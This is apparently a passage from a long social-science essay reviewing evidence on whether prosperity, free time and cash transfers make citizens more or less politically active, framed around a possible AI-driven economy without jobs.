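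This alone could fill the rich world with democracies. Suppose growth did nothing to bring dictatorships down, so that they fell as rarely in rich countries as in the poorest, at 0.66 percent a year. Democracies above $6,000 collapsed at about 0.14 percent a year. In the long run, the democratic share of rich countries would settle at

0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.14) = about 83 percent

Most rich countries would then be democracies even if their people had never pushed harder for a say than people in poor countries did.

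Przeworski and Limongi concluded that development does not produce democracy. This seems too strong given their own figures, in which dictatorships fell about eight times as often in the $4,001–6,000 income band as in the poorest one. They argue that no level of income predicts when a dictatorship will fall, and that rich dictatorships become more stable again. But the evidence for the second point is thin, because the data contain only 62 years of dictatorship and three transitions above $6,000. Boix and Stokes (2003) make this objection and add that the post-1950 data leave out the earlier spread of democracy in Western Europe. Using data from the mid-nineteenth century onward, they found that before the Second World War development did even more to bring about democracy than to sustain it.

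Przeworski and Limongi tentatively explain the survival of rich democracies by suggesting that people who already live well gain less from seizing everything, and that a fight for power would destroy more of what they have. Would-be dictators who are comfortable would therefore have less reason to try to take power. The same reasoning is relevant to the pacification claim, because it implies that a dictator's comfortable subjects would be less willing to risk a revolt.

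### Comparing each country with itself

A more basic objection is that something else might make countries both rich and democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries have differed in many other ways for centuries. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) addressed this with fixed effects, the method that weakened Ross's result on oil. It tests whether a country such as Colombia gets more democratic as it gets richer.

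Acemoglu and colleagues found that the effect of income on democracy almost disappeared when they added country fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between countries. Without these controls, a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.05 five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. With them, the rise was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no link between growth and democratisation within countries over the whole twentieth century. They did find a link over 500 years, which they attribute to early turning points, such as the kind of colony Europeans founded, that set some societies on a path to both wealth and democracy.

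If growth changes a society over a generation, a study that looks only five years ahead will miss most of the change, even with fixed effects. Treisman (2019), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, also used fixed effects, but with data going back to 1820 and longer time spans. A tenfold higher income raised a dictatorship's estimated chance of introducing at least minimally competitive elections by 1.5 percentage points over one year, which could easily be due to chance, and by 69 points over twenty years. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that the effect of income also differs between former colonies and other countries, so a worldwide average near zero can hide real effects.

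Treisman thinks growth prepares a country for democracy but that the change usually doesn't come until the ruler leaves office. In the short run, he found, faster growth makes a dictator more likely to stay in power. If he is right, the same country can provide evidence for both sides of this dispute, because a population that is getting richer may seem content with a successful ruler for twenty years and then refuse to accept a similar successor.

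The longer-run evidence makes it likely that development has helped end dictatorships, though it is still unclear by how much. But whether a regime falls or survives is only indirect evidence of what ordinary people want.

### What people raised in security want

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied people's wants directly. He theorized that people care most about whichever important need is still unmet, and that the priorities they form when young tend to last. A man who grew up poor may go on worrying about money long after he has plenty, while his daughter, who never went without, takes money for granted and cares more about free speech and having a say.

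In early 1970, interviewers in six Western European countries asked people to pick the two most desirable goals from a list of four:

- keeping order in the country
- giving people more say in important political decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting free speech

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart classed people who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices as "acquisitive", and people who chose more political say and free speech as "post-bourgeois". He later called them materialists and postmaterialists, the names still used today. About half of respondents fell into neither group, mostly because they chose one goal of each kind.

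Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists in every country, but much less so among the young. In West Germany, 23 percent of people aged 16 to 24 were postmaterialists, compared with 2 percent of those aged 65 or over. In Britain, the figures were 14 and 5 percent. Inglehart had predicted a smaller gap in Britain, because it had been the richest of the six countries before the war and had grown about half as fast as the others since. The gap between young and old followed each country's economic history. Young people may also worry less about prices because they have fewer responsibilities, but they have fewer responsibilities in every country, so this would not explain why the gap varied.

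Only later data could show whether the young would keep these priorities as they aged. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart reported that the predicted change had occurred, citing differences between generations, differences between rich and poor countries, and the trend over 35 years. His data end before the 2008 financial crisis. Because the theory is about security rather than income, it predicts that people who grew up amid insecure work and expensive housing will put a lower priority on having a say, even in a country richer than it was in 1970.

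The index's main weakness as a test of the pacification claim is that it only ranks goals. Suppose a mother rates the importance of each goal out of ten. She gives prices 9, order 8, having a say 6 and free speech 5, so she counts as a materialist. Then her family's income becomes secure and her street safe. Her rating for prices falls to 3, order to 4 and having a say to 5, while free speech stays at 5. She is now a postmaterialist, although she wants a say slightly less than before. Inglehart deliberately chose a forced ranking because most people favour all four goals and politics often requires a choice between them. The ranking is a good way to learn what people would put first, but a rising score doesn't prove that they want control more strongly.

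Inglehart and the German political scientist Christian Welzel later developed a broader measure, which runs from survival values to self-expression values. Inglehart (2007) discusses it in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*. It combines the old index with questions about happiness, trust in other people, tolerance of homosexuality and willingness to sign a petition. Inglehart and Welzel argued that development gives people the means to make their own choices, that people with those means come to value choice, and that this creates pressure for democracy. The petition question brings the measure closer to action, but the questions about happiness and trust take it further away, because a cheerful, trusting person with no interest in politics would score well on both.

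### Students in revolt

The student protests of the late 1960s fit Inglehart's theory better than Marcuse's. Inglehart cites the sociologist Richard Flacks's study of University of Chicago students, in which those from affluent homes were much more likely to become activists. In the 1970 survey, an average of 71 percent of postmaterialists approved of student demonstrations, compared with 16 percent of materialists. This is some evidence that the index measures more than a declining worry about prices.

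France had the largest revolt, in May 1968. In the parliamentary elections that followed, younger members of the modern middle class shifted to the left compared with 1967, while the working class shifted on balance towards the party of President Charles de Gaulle. Inglehart argues that workers shifted because many had only recently become fairly prosperous and feared losing their gains to disorder. Tocqueville had said much the same about people of moderate wealth. But the working class had not been quiet that May, when millions of French workers went on strike.

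If Inglehart is right, demand for control could dip when people first become comfortable and rise again among their children. But the students who protested also had free time, lived close together and could organise without risking a job, so we can't tell how much of their protest was due to comfort.

### Prosperous workers in Luton

People have long argued about whether high wages make workers bolder or tamer. *The Affluent Worker and the Thesis of Embourgeoisement* (Goldthorpe, Lockwood and colleagues, 1967) quotes John Millar of Glasgow, who observed in about 1790 that well-paid British workers, whom employers had to court, were standing up for their political rights. In the 1870s and 1880s, by contrast, Friedrich Engels complained that British workers had not used the votes they gained in 1867 to take over Parliament. He blamed their craving for respectability, which Britain's prosperity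 encouraged.

Engels's view became popular again in the 1950s. British living standards rose quickly, the Conservatives won three elections in a row with growing majorities, and many commentators concluded that workers were becoming middle class and abandoning the Labour Party.

Goldthorpe and colleagues doubted that prosperity was turning workers into Conservatives, so they tested the idea where it was most likely to be true. They chose Luton, a booming industrial town north of London with few old union traditions, and interviewed 229 manual workers at three firms known for good industrial relations. All were married men aged 21 to 46 who earned at least £17 a week in October 1962. The researchers also interviewed 54 white-collar workers, whose incomes were broadly similar. The manual workers supported Labour at least as strongly as those in the rest of the country, and Crewe (1973) notes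 that their stable support for the party was above the national average.

The Spectator's *Poll parrots* objected that 71 percent of the men had moved to Luton from elsewhere and that the researchers did not say where from. The town had many Irish and some Welsh immigrants, who may have brought their political loyalties with them. If so, the claim that Luton was typical would be weaker, but the men would have kept those loyalties despite high wages.

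Supporting Labour is also different from wanting control. When the researchers asked what kept the men in their jobs, 69 percent of the semi-skilled workers mentioned pay, and 24 percent gave it as their only reason. Outside work, most of the men spent their time at home with their families and no longer took part in traditional working-class social life. Tocqueville would still have worried about men who voted Labour for the sake of their wages and otherwise stayed at home, even though they had not become Conservatives.

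### A middle class that works for the state

China has produced a far larger group of newly comfortable people, under a government they cannot vote out. The political scientist Jie Chen surveyed residents of Beijing, Chengdu and Xi'an in late 2007 and early 2008 and also conducted in-depth interviews. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2014), Chen was pessimistic about the middle class as a force for democracy. Its members supported democratic principles less than poorer people did, and support was weakest among those who worked for the state or its companies. Chen attributes this to the fact that these people owe their position to the party and expect to keep it only while the party rules.

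Other studies of China give a different picture. *Democratic Values Among Chinese People* (Lu, 2004) used a June 2001 national survey and found that the middle class supported democracy more than any other class, and the young more than the old, as Inglehart would predict. *The Paradox of Middle-Class Attitudes in China* (2016) drew on fieldwork in Ningbo and found middle-class people who expressed strong support for democracy alongside seemingly contradictory views on stability and reform. The surveys covered different places and years, so they don't directly contradict each other. It is also hard to know how frank respondents were. State employees have the most to lose by giving a disloyal answer, so fear could produce part of the pattern that Chen attributes to their interests.

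Chen's result resembles Gengler's finding in Bahrain, where people who lived more comfortably were politically quieter if the state treated them as its own. In both countries, what people expected to lose under a different government may have mattered as much as how well they lived.

China was also not especially rich when these researchers did their work. Even in 2016, its income per head was below $15,000, and according to Treisman, dictatorship is still common at that level. Above about $25,000, he finds only democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Singapore is therefore the only place so far where people have become very rich through work and trade but still have only limited power to replace their government.

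### Growth without jobs

Lipset treated industrialization, urbanization, wealth and education as so closely connected that they formed a single factor. This makes it hard to say which of these changes raised the demand for control. Inglehart had the same difficulty with education, which was among the best predictors of postmaterialism. He could not separate the effect of what people learned at school from the effect of growing up in a secure home.

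The distinction matters because AI could provide the wealth without the jobs. Wealth and the other changes have already come separately to some extent in the oil monarchies, and Treisman describes the Gulf states as having grown rich without modernising.

Some versions of modernisation theory depend more on the work people do than on their wealth. Przeworski and Limongi describe a common one, in which production becomes so complex that it needs the willing cooperation of employees, who know things their superiors don't. A dictator can then no longer run the economy by command. Like Millar's remark about employers courting workers, this argument depends on workers' leverage, so it would fail in an economy that machines could run alone.

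Inglehart's argument would hold up better after the change, because it requires only that children grow up secure. In the family in the flat, the parents may remember rent and wages and keep worrying about the monthly payment. Their children would have no such memories, and on his theory they would place a higher priority on having a say than their parents do. They would also grow up never having had colleagues, a union or an employer who needed them.

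## How do time, money and work shape who takes part in politics?

People who want a say in government don't always take part in politics. In the 1990s, the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that many people stay out "because they can't, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked". Newman, Johnson and Lown call this the standing wisdom in the field in *The “Daily Grind”*. An economy that ran on AI would affect all three reasons, and probably not in the same direction.

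### What it takes to take part

Researchers already knew that educated and well-paid people were more politically active, but they had not explained why. In *Beyond SES*, Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) argued that such people have more of three resources: time, money and civic skills. Civic skills are communication and organising skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or running a meeting. People start learning them early in life and develop them further at work, in associations and in places of worship.

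The theory is called the resource model, and its evidence comes from the Citizen Participation Study. The researchers surveyed more than 15,000 American adults by telephone and then interviewed 2,517 of them in person (Verba, Schlozman and colleagues, 2017, *American Citizen Participation Screener Study, 1990*).

After the 1996 election, Schlozman and her co-authors reported in The American Prospect that free time was unrelated to income and depended on whether people had a job, a working spouse or small children. Money was spread far less evenly than time. Families with incomes above $125,000 made up 3 percent of the sample and cast 4 percent of the votes, but gave 35 percent of the campaign money.

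Different political acts also depend on different resources. According to Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of old notes by graduate students, income strongly predicts donations. Civic skills and political interest predict who gives time, but income does not. For voting, interest matters more than any of the resources.

Suppose two neighbours each earn $50,000 a year and have the same amount of free time and the same interest in politics. One manages a clinic's office, where she chairs a weekly meeting and writes to insurers and officials. The other drives a delivery van alone. Then the town council proposes closing their library.

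| Act | What best predicts it | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against the council | Interest in politics | Both are about equally likely to do it |
| Donating to a campaign | Income | Both are about equally likely to do it |
| Writing to the council or organising a meeting | Civic skills, along with interest | The manager is more likely to do it |

The manager can write a good letter in half an hour because she writes letters every week. The driver might spend a whole evening on one and still not send it. In the voting formula, the manager has a lower C, the time and effort needed to act, and probably a higher p, the chance of making a difference. One of her colleagues may also use the library and ask her to join the campaign, but the driver works alone in his van, so he has no colleague beside him to ask.

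Jobs like the manager's go disproportionately to people with more education. The Economic Policy Institute's *Use of politically relevant skills, by education* shows that in a 2019 American survey, 71 percent of workers with a college degree had organised or run meetings at work, compared with 36 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Even so, the Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* describes work as more egalitarian in this respect than other areas of life. Workers discuss politics most often with friends and family, then with colleagues, many of whom support a different party.

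Now suppose AI takes both neighbours' jobs and each receives $100,000 a year. They can donate more, although their donations may have less influence if the owners of AI companies have become far richer. They each have about 40 more free hours a week. The manager keeps her skills, at least for a while, and the driver loses few because he hardly used any at work. But their children will never practise these skills in a job or have a colleague invite them to a meeting. If the model is right, people will have more time for politics, but after a generation they will be less able to use it well and will be invited to take part less often.

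### Do people learn politics at work?

This prediction assumes that people pick up political skills in their jobs. But confident people may be more likely both to get jobs that involve meetings and to join campaigns, even if they learn nothing at work that helps them in politics. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, tested this with a Swedish panel survey, which questioned the same people more than once, and found that practising civic skills at work had no effect on political participation. Adman argued that earlier studies had overestimated the effect because they compared different people at a single point in time. If Adman is right, the end of work would damage political life less than the resource model implies.

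Other researchers still think work matters. *Empowered for democracy* (2026) argues that supervising others makes employees feel more empowered, which makes them more involved in politics. A study of more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries, described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, linked having a say at work to being more active in civic life. But people who speak up at work may speak up everywhere, so this comparison doesn't settle the disagreement with Adman.

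Burns, Schlozman and Verba (2001), in *The Private Roots of Public Action*, found that American women took part in an average of 1.96 out of eight kinds of political activity, compared with 2.27 for men. They attribute much of the gap to education and work, since women were less likely to have jobs, and those who worked full-time were less likely to have jobs that encourage participation. Yet women were more likely than men to vote, which fits the claim that voting depends less on skills than other political activities do.

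Work can also affect whether people vote without teaching them new skills. A study summarised by PoliSciData found that turnout among local government employees was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than among private-sector employees, and that most of the difference disappeared when they retired. People keep their skills when they retire, so skills are an unlikely explanation. Local employees probably vote more because the election determines who their boss will be, or because their colleagues talk about it.

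### Free time in a poor village

The best-known study of people with a lot of free time and no work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village built around a textile factory. Before the factory closed in 1929, the village was a stronghold of the Social Democratic Party, with an active theatre club and a workers' library. After the closure, about three quarters of families came to depend on unemployment payments. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reports that by the early 1930s the unemployed villagers read and organised much less than before, even though they had more free time.

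| Activity | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the party's main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Membership of the party's cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

Prices don't explain these declines. The library had stopped charging for loans, and the party had cut its fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The main newspaper cost unemployed readers four groschen, while a lighter paper with the same politics cost ten, yet the main newspaper lost more than twice as large a share of its subscribers. The cremation society grew because membership saved a family from a large bill when somebody died.

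Political loyalties in Marienthal hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80 percent of the vote in 1929 and 79 percent in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90 percent, but voting was compulsory, so this is weak evidence of motivation. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that people still held their convictions but no longer acted on them.

The villagers were also very poor, with incomes averaging about a quarter of normal wages. One boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Poverty seems to explain part of their withdrawal, because even among these mostly jobless families, those with slightly more money coped better. Families that Jahoda and colleagues called "unbroken" had incomes averaging 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult. Families in despair or apathy averaged between 19 and 25.

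Along with their income, the villagers had lost the factory that had been the centre of their social life, and several told the researchers that they missed the company and variety of working there. Generous payments might have prevented the hunger without replacing either. So we can't tell from Marienthal whether people with ample incomes would also have withdrawn from politics, but free time alone was not enough to keep the villagers active.

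### Losing a job today

Modern studies that follow individuals over time find smaller effects on voting. *Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) used British data from 1991 to 2020 and found that people who had been unemployed were slightly less likely to vote. The effect was about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or around 2 percentage points if three quarters of people normally vote. It was about four times as large at age 20 and weak or absent after 35.

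Azzollini also cites a Swedish study by Österman and Brännlund, which found a similar pattern by age. In that study, unemployment reduced turnout less among people whose former colleagues voted at high rates. This suggests that colleagues can have a lasting influence even if they don't teach each other any skills.

In an economy without jobs, older people who lose their work may keep voting out of habit, but young people could enter adulthood without forming the habit. However, part of unemployment's effect on young people today may come from shame and from losing touch with friends. A 20-year-old would have much less reason to feel ashamed if nobody else had a job either.

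Losing a job can also draw people into politics. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2024) compared Brazilian workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers elsewhere who kept theirs. Losing a job raised the chance of joining a party by more than 12 percent. It raised the chance of running for local office by 6 percent in the first election cycle and by up to 28 percent in the next two. Few people run for office, so even a 28 percent increase adds few candidates. Laid-off workers were also more likely to donate to candidates and work on campaigns.

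Some of them were looking for a new salary. Candidacies increased most among people who could expect to lose the most income and in towns that could pay councillors more. Joining the winning party can also help a Brazilian get a government job. People with a generous guaranteed income would need such a salary or job less.

Free time seems to have mattered too. Brazilian workers can claim unemployment benefit only if at least 16 months have passed since their last layoff, so Barros and Schmeißer compared people just above and just below that limit. Eligibility made people more likely to join a party or run for office, especially if they were well educated. If they had wanted office only for the salary, the benefit should have made them less interested in it. The benefit gave people money as well as time, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two, but the recipients' situation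 was closer to that of the family in the flat than anything in Marienthal was. Experiments that give people cash without a layoff are a better test of what money does.

However, these Brazilians had all recently held formal jobs, and those who entered politics because of a layoff tended to have more education and higher previous wages than other candidates. This supports the view that free time helps people who already have skills, but it doesn't show what free time would do for people who had never worked.

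### More leisure, but for what?

People with more free time don't necessarily use it for politics. When many Americans lost their jobs in the recession that began in 2007, they spent much of their extra leisure sleeping and watching television, and socialising declined, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Could the Recession Lead to Greater Political Engagement?*. Newman and colleagues studied 590 working Americans in a 2005 survey and found that people who worked longer hours were no less politically active, but people with longer commutes were less active, mainly because poorer commuters lost interest in politics. If that result is right, eliminating commutes might increase participation more than eliminating work would.

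Pensioners are a more encouraging example, because many have free time and a secure income. They also vote more than young people, as researchers have observed since the 1930s. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Volunteering Increases After Retirement* (2022) reports that retirement led people to volunteer more in the United States and in every European country studied. According to Population Europe, retirees in English-speaking countries mostly gave more time to voluntary work they already did, while those in continental Europe were more likely to start volunteering for the first time. So people can take up new commitments when they have time, although volunteering is not the same as pressing the government for something.

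Pensioners also have organisations that encourage them to act. In the Citizen Participation Study, 24 percent of Social Security recipients belonged to an organisation concerned with that programme, compared with 2 percent of welfare recipients. These organisations helped pensioners defend Social Security. But most pensioners had worked for decades, during which they could form habits, friendships and skills. Their grandchildren might live like pensioners from the age of 18, without ever having worked.

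Hirschman's idea that quiet citizens hold political resources in reserve drew on the political scientist Robert Dahl. If people already have resources they don't use, that is a reason to expect extra resources to have less effect on participation. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl argued that people leave resources unused because they care more about family, friends, work and play. Working-class residents of one neighbourhood organised to stop a developer from putting up metal houses, won, and then mostly went back to their private lives.

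If Dahl is right, giving people more time and money won't necessarily make them more active, since they weren't using all they already had. But the New Haven residents also had to know how to organise when the threat appeared. People who had lost those skills would still have plenty of unused time and money, but might not realise until a crisis that they could do little with them.

### What could replace the workplace?

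People also practise civic skills outside work. In The American Prospect, Schlozman and her co-authors noted that a blue-collar American was more likely to practise them in church than in a union, because many more blue-collar workers belonged to churches. Churches also spread these opportunities fairly evenly between rich and poor, much more so than other associations. In both 1967 and 1990, people at the top of the income scale were three times as likely as those at the bottom to be active members of those other associations.

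Associations may also depend on work more than they seem to. Marienthal's clubs declined even though nobody needed a job to join. If unions disappeared along with jobs, churches and choirs might still teach people skills such as running a meeting, without replacing the leverage that unions get from being able to strike.

Schools are another possible replacement. Burns and colleagues call formal education the most important resource for political participation. In Dutch data from *Reinforcing the educational divide at work* (Geurkink and colleagues, 2025), 89.3 percent of university graduates voted, compared with 64.9 percent of people who had only completed primary school. The shares who contacted politicians were 19.6 percent and 2.1 percent. Educated people differ in many other ways, so schooling may not cause all of this gap. Still, a society without jobs could keep its schools and have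 pupils debate, write to officials and help run the school.

AI tools could make some skills less necessary. With an AI assistant, the van driver could write as good a letter as the office manager, find out when the council meets and prepare a speech. The closest precedent is the internet, which also made it easier to find information and contact officials. Schlozman, Verba and Brady found no evidence that the internet had made Americans' political voices more equal. An AI assistant can do more of the work than a website, but it would still mainly help people who already wanted to take part.

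Making participation easier could also make it less effective. Suppose the mother in the school campaign has 500 at stake (B) and a 2 percent chance of making the difference (p), so p·B is 10. An assistant cuts the effort her part takes from 8 to 1, in the same units, which makes joining much more attractive. But if every parent's assistant sends a polished letter each week, officials may stop reading them. If her chance of making the difference fell to 0.1 percent, p·B would be only 0.5, and joining would not be worth even an effort of 1.

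An assistant might also take over from the colleague in asking people to join in. It could tell the parents in the flat about a meeting on what the neighbourhood may build and offer to introduce them to others who object. Whoever controlled the assistant would then have a lot of influence over which meetings the parents heard about.

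## What happens to political activity when people are given money?

Richer people take more part in politics than poorer people, but they also differ in education, health and upbringing, so comparing them doesn't show what effect money has. Researchers learn more when a lottery or a government rule gives money to some people and not to others like them. The resource model predicts that recipients will become more politically active, while the pacification claim predicts they will become less active.

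### A thousand dollars a month

The best evidence on cash alone comes from an American trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch. Non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults chosen at random, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. The researchers tracked voting through official records and conducted surveys and interviews.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, David Broockman and co-authors report that the money had no effect on political participation or engagement. They could also rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between Americans whose incomes differ by the same amount, $12,000 a year. Most of that gap must therefore come from other differences between richer and poorer people.

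An average effect of zero could hide some people becoming quieter while others became more active. The interviews count against this, because almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. One recipient who avoided politics explained that "my personal peace is more important" than events outside. People in the comparison group gave similar reasons for staying out of politics, so the remark doesn't show that the money pacified this recipient. Another recipient began going to political events because a friend she had met while volunteering introduced her to a politically active circle.

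The money made recipients slightly fonder of their state governor, who had no role in the payments. Their feelings towards their own and other racial groups also warmed by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenResearch suggests that people in a good mood judge everyone a little more kindly. The warmer feelings towards governors are the closest the trial came to showing contentment with those in power, and they didn't make people vote less.

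### The same money with fewer conditions

Finland's government changed the rules of a payment more than its size. It chose 2,000 people at random from about 175,000 who were receiving minimum unemployment benefits, and paid them €560 a month from January 2017 to December 2018. The others received about the same amount, but they could lose it if they stopped looking for work, and it ended if they found a job. The 2,000 kept their money either way, so only those of them who found work had a noticeably higher income.

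Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, matched both groups to electronic voting registers, which covered 655 recipients and 53,867 people in the comparison group. In the municipal elections of April 2017, 35.9 percent of the comparison group voted. Turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval about −0.2 to 6.0), so the average effect was probably positive but could have been zero.

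The increase came from people who vote in some elections and not in others. Hirvonen and colleagues estimated each person's chance of voting from characteristics such as age and education. Turnout rose by 6.5 percentage points in the middle half of the sample, but did not clearly change in the quarter least likely to vote or the quarter most likely to. In the national elections of April 2019, four months after the payments ended, turnout in the middle group was still 4.9 points higher. By 2021 the estimated effect had fallen to 3.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

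Extra income doesn't seem to explain the increase. Turnout rose by 5.4 points among people who stayed unemployed for most of 2017, and so received about the same money as before. Among those who had work for most of the year, and so gained the most money, turnout fell by an estimated 2.3 points, but that group was small and the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 8.

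A telephone survey near the end of the experiment suggests another explanation. Recipients trusted parliament more and were more likely to feel they had been able to influence social issues. The difference in felt influence was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile. Feeling more influential resembles a rise in p, the voting formula's term for a person's chance of making a difference. But only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey. When Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the wider population, the change in trust remained among middling voters, but the change in felt influence was no longer statistically significant.

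Recipients also knew they were part of a much-discussed national experiment, while most of the comparison group didn't know the experiment existed. A government letter saying you've been chosen to try out a new policy could make anyone more interested in politics. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that such an effect should have appeared in everyone, not just in people who were unsure whether to vote. This isn't very convincing, because by their own theory those people respond most to any encouragement.

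The two experiments suggest that how the state treats people who receive cash affects their political activity more than the cash itself does. The Americans became much better off and voted no more than before. The Finns' incomes hardly changed, but they no longer had to satisfy an official to keep their benefits, and they probably voted more. Soss's interviews with American welfare recipients suggested the same thing, but they were not a randomized experiment.

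### Alaska's oil cheques

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and began paying every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue in 1982. According to rentier theory, this should have made Alaskans less politically active. The dividend normally arrives about a month before the November elections. From 1982 to 2000, it ranged from $300 to $2,000.

Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared changes in Alaska's turnout with changes in the rest of the United States. Over the elections from 1978 to 2000, Alaska's dividend was associated with turnout 6.8 percentage points higher, but the estimates vary a lot. For the 1982 election alone, the increase is 8.3 points without adjusting for changes in the states' population and economy and 18.2 points with the full adjustment. In survey data on individual voters over the whole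 period, it is 4.7 points before adjusting for state-level conditions and only 0.7 points after, which could easily be chance.

Only one state paid a dividend, so the estimates also include the effects of anything else unusual about Alaska in those years, such as its oil boom and fast-growing population. Alaska also abolished its state income tax between the first election in the data and the first dividend. If ending the tax lowered turnout, the dividend must have raised it by more than the estimates suggest. Alaskans did not become less likely to vote overall when their state government stopped taxing their income and started sending them money. However, they still paid federal income tax and could still vote their state government out.

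James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, instead used changes in the size of the dividend. They found that a 10 percent ($190) increase in the dividend raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 points. A single event such as the abolition of the tax can't easily explain why turnout is higher in years with bigger dividends.

This effect is too large for money alone to explain. OpenResearch's recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, or 60 times $190. If every $190 added 1.4 points, their turnout would have risen by 84 points. More likely, a cheque from the state shortly before an election draws people's attention to the state. The survey data that James and colleagues examined suggest that larger cheques made people less apathetic about voting.

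### Pensioners who stayed at home

People voted less after receiving money in only one case here, an older Alaskan programme called the Longevity Bonus. It paid $100 a month to residents aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Officials sorted applications into numbered batches and did not process them strictly in order of arrival, so it was partly a matter of luck who received a first cheque before the election of 2 November 1976.

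*Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?* (Mahdavi 2019), a draft paper, compared 448 registered voters who had applied before the election. Those who got their first cheque before the election were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote than those who got it afterwards (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 19 points). In Fairbanks, 12 of the 20 people paid before the election voted, compared with 30 of the 35 paid after it. Among people paid within a month or so of the election, the gap was about 20 points, but there were only 83 people in that group.

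Mahdavi suggests that the cheque let people do something they preferred to voting, such as going on holiday or hunting. If so, the effect should disappear once everyone has had their money. Both groups had applied for the same bonus and could expect to live on it for years, so the study compares when people were paid, not how comfortable they were. Mahdavi also mentions that people may have taken a prompt payment as a sign that the government was effective and didn't need their vote, which is closer to contentment. The data can't distinguish these explanations. They also don't record how the two groups voted before 1976, so the result, which comes from 448 people, could partly reflect an existing difference between the groups.

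The result is also hard to reconcile with the later evidence that dividends arriving a month before an election raise turnout. Age doesn't clearly explain the difference. Everyone on the Longevity Bonus was over 65, and James and colleagues find the largest effects among the young, but Loeffler found stronger effects among older Alaskans, at least in the early years of the dividend.

### Children of the Eastern Cherokee

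The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe in North Carolina, gives its members an unconditional share of its casino profits. Hirvonen and colleagues put the payments at about $4,700 a year. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) used a long-running study of local children to compare families who received this money with nearby families who did not.

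The payments had no effect on whether parents voted in American elections, but they made children from initially poorer families more likely to vote as adults. Loeffler, citing an earlier version of the study, gives the increase as about 9 points. Akee and colleagues conclude that voting depends heavily on skills and other personal resources that people acquire long before voting age.

If Akee and colleagues are right, an experiment that pays adults for three years will miss most of what money does. The parents in the flat might vote as they always had, while a secure childhood changed their son and daughter. Inglehart also thought that security matters most in childhood, but he was writing about what people want, and Akee and colleagues measured only whether people vote. Their result also comes from poor families, so it may show what happens when hardship ends rather than when comfort increases.

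### Health cover by lottery

In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for poor people. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2011) found that in the first year, people who won the lottery were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance than those who lost. They also had less medical debt and said they were in better health.

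Baicker and Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, found that Medicaid raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7 percent in relative terms, so if 40 percent of a group would otherwise have voted, nearly 43 percent did. Among men, the increase was 18 percent. It seems to have come from people registering to vote for the first time. American benefits offices have to offer applicants the chance to register, so that offer may have mattered as much as the insurance. There was no sign of an increase in later elections up to November 2010, although health cover could have made people more secure for much longer.

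Studies of cash benefits in Latin America are less useful here because most of those programmes set conditions, such as attending health checks or keeping children in school. Loeffler's review reports that turnout rose by around 2 to 7 points in some programmes. But one of the best-known results, from Mexico, disappeared when other researchers reanalysed it.

### Quieter, or just unchanged?

The table sets the main results side by side.

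| Study | Payment | Compared with | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for 3 years | People paid $50 a month | No detectable change |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | €560 a month for 2 years | People on similar but conditional benefits | +2.9 points (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| Loeffler | $300–2,000 a year, permanent | Other states | +6.8 points in state data, +0.7 in individual data |
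| James and colleagues | The same dividend | Years with smaller cheques | +1.4 points per extra $190 (elections for governor) |
| Mahdavi | $100 a month from age 65 | People paid just after the election | −10 points (−19 to −1) |
| Akee and colleagues | About $4,700 a year, continuing | Families without payments | Parents: none. Children from poorer families: about +9 points |
| Baicker and Finkelstein | Public health insurance | People the lottery did not select | +7 percent in 2008, then none |

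Only Mahdavi's study shows people becoming less politically active, and that effect probably depends on when the cheque arrived. In the other studies, turnout rose or stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that any improvement in people's finances makes them lose interest in politics.

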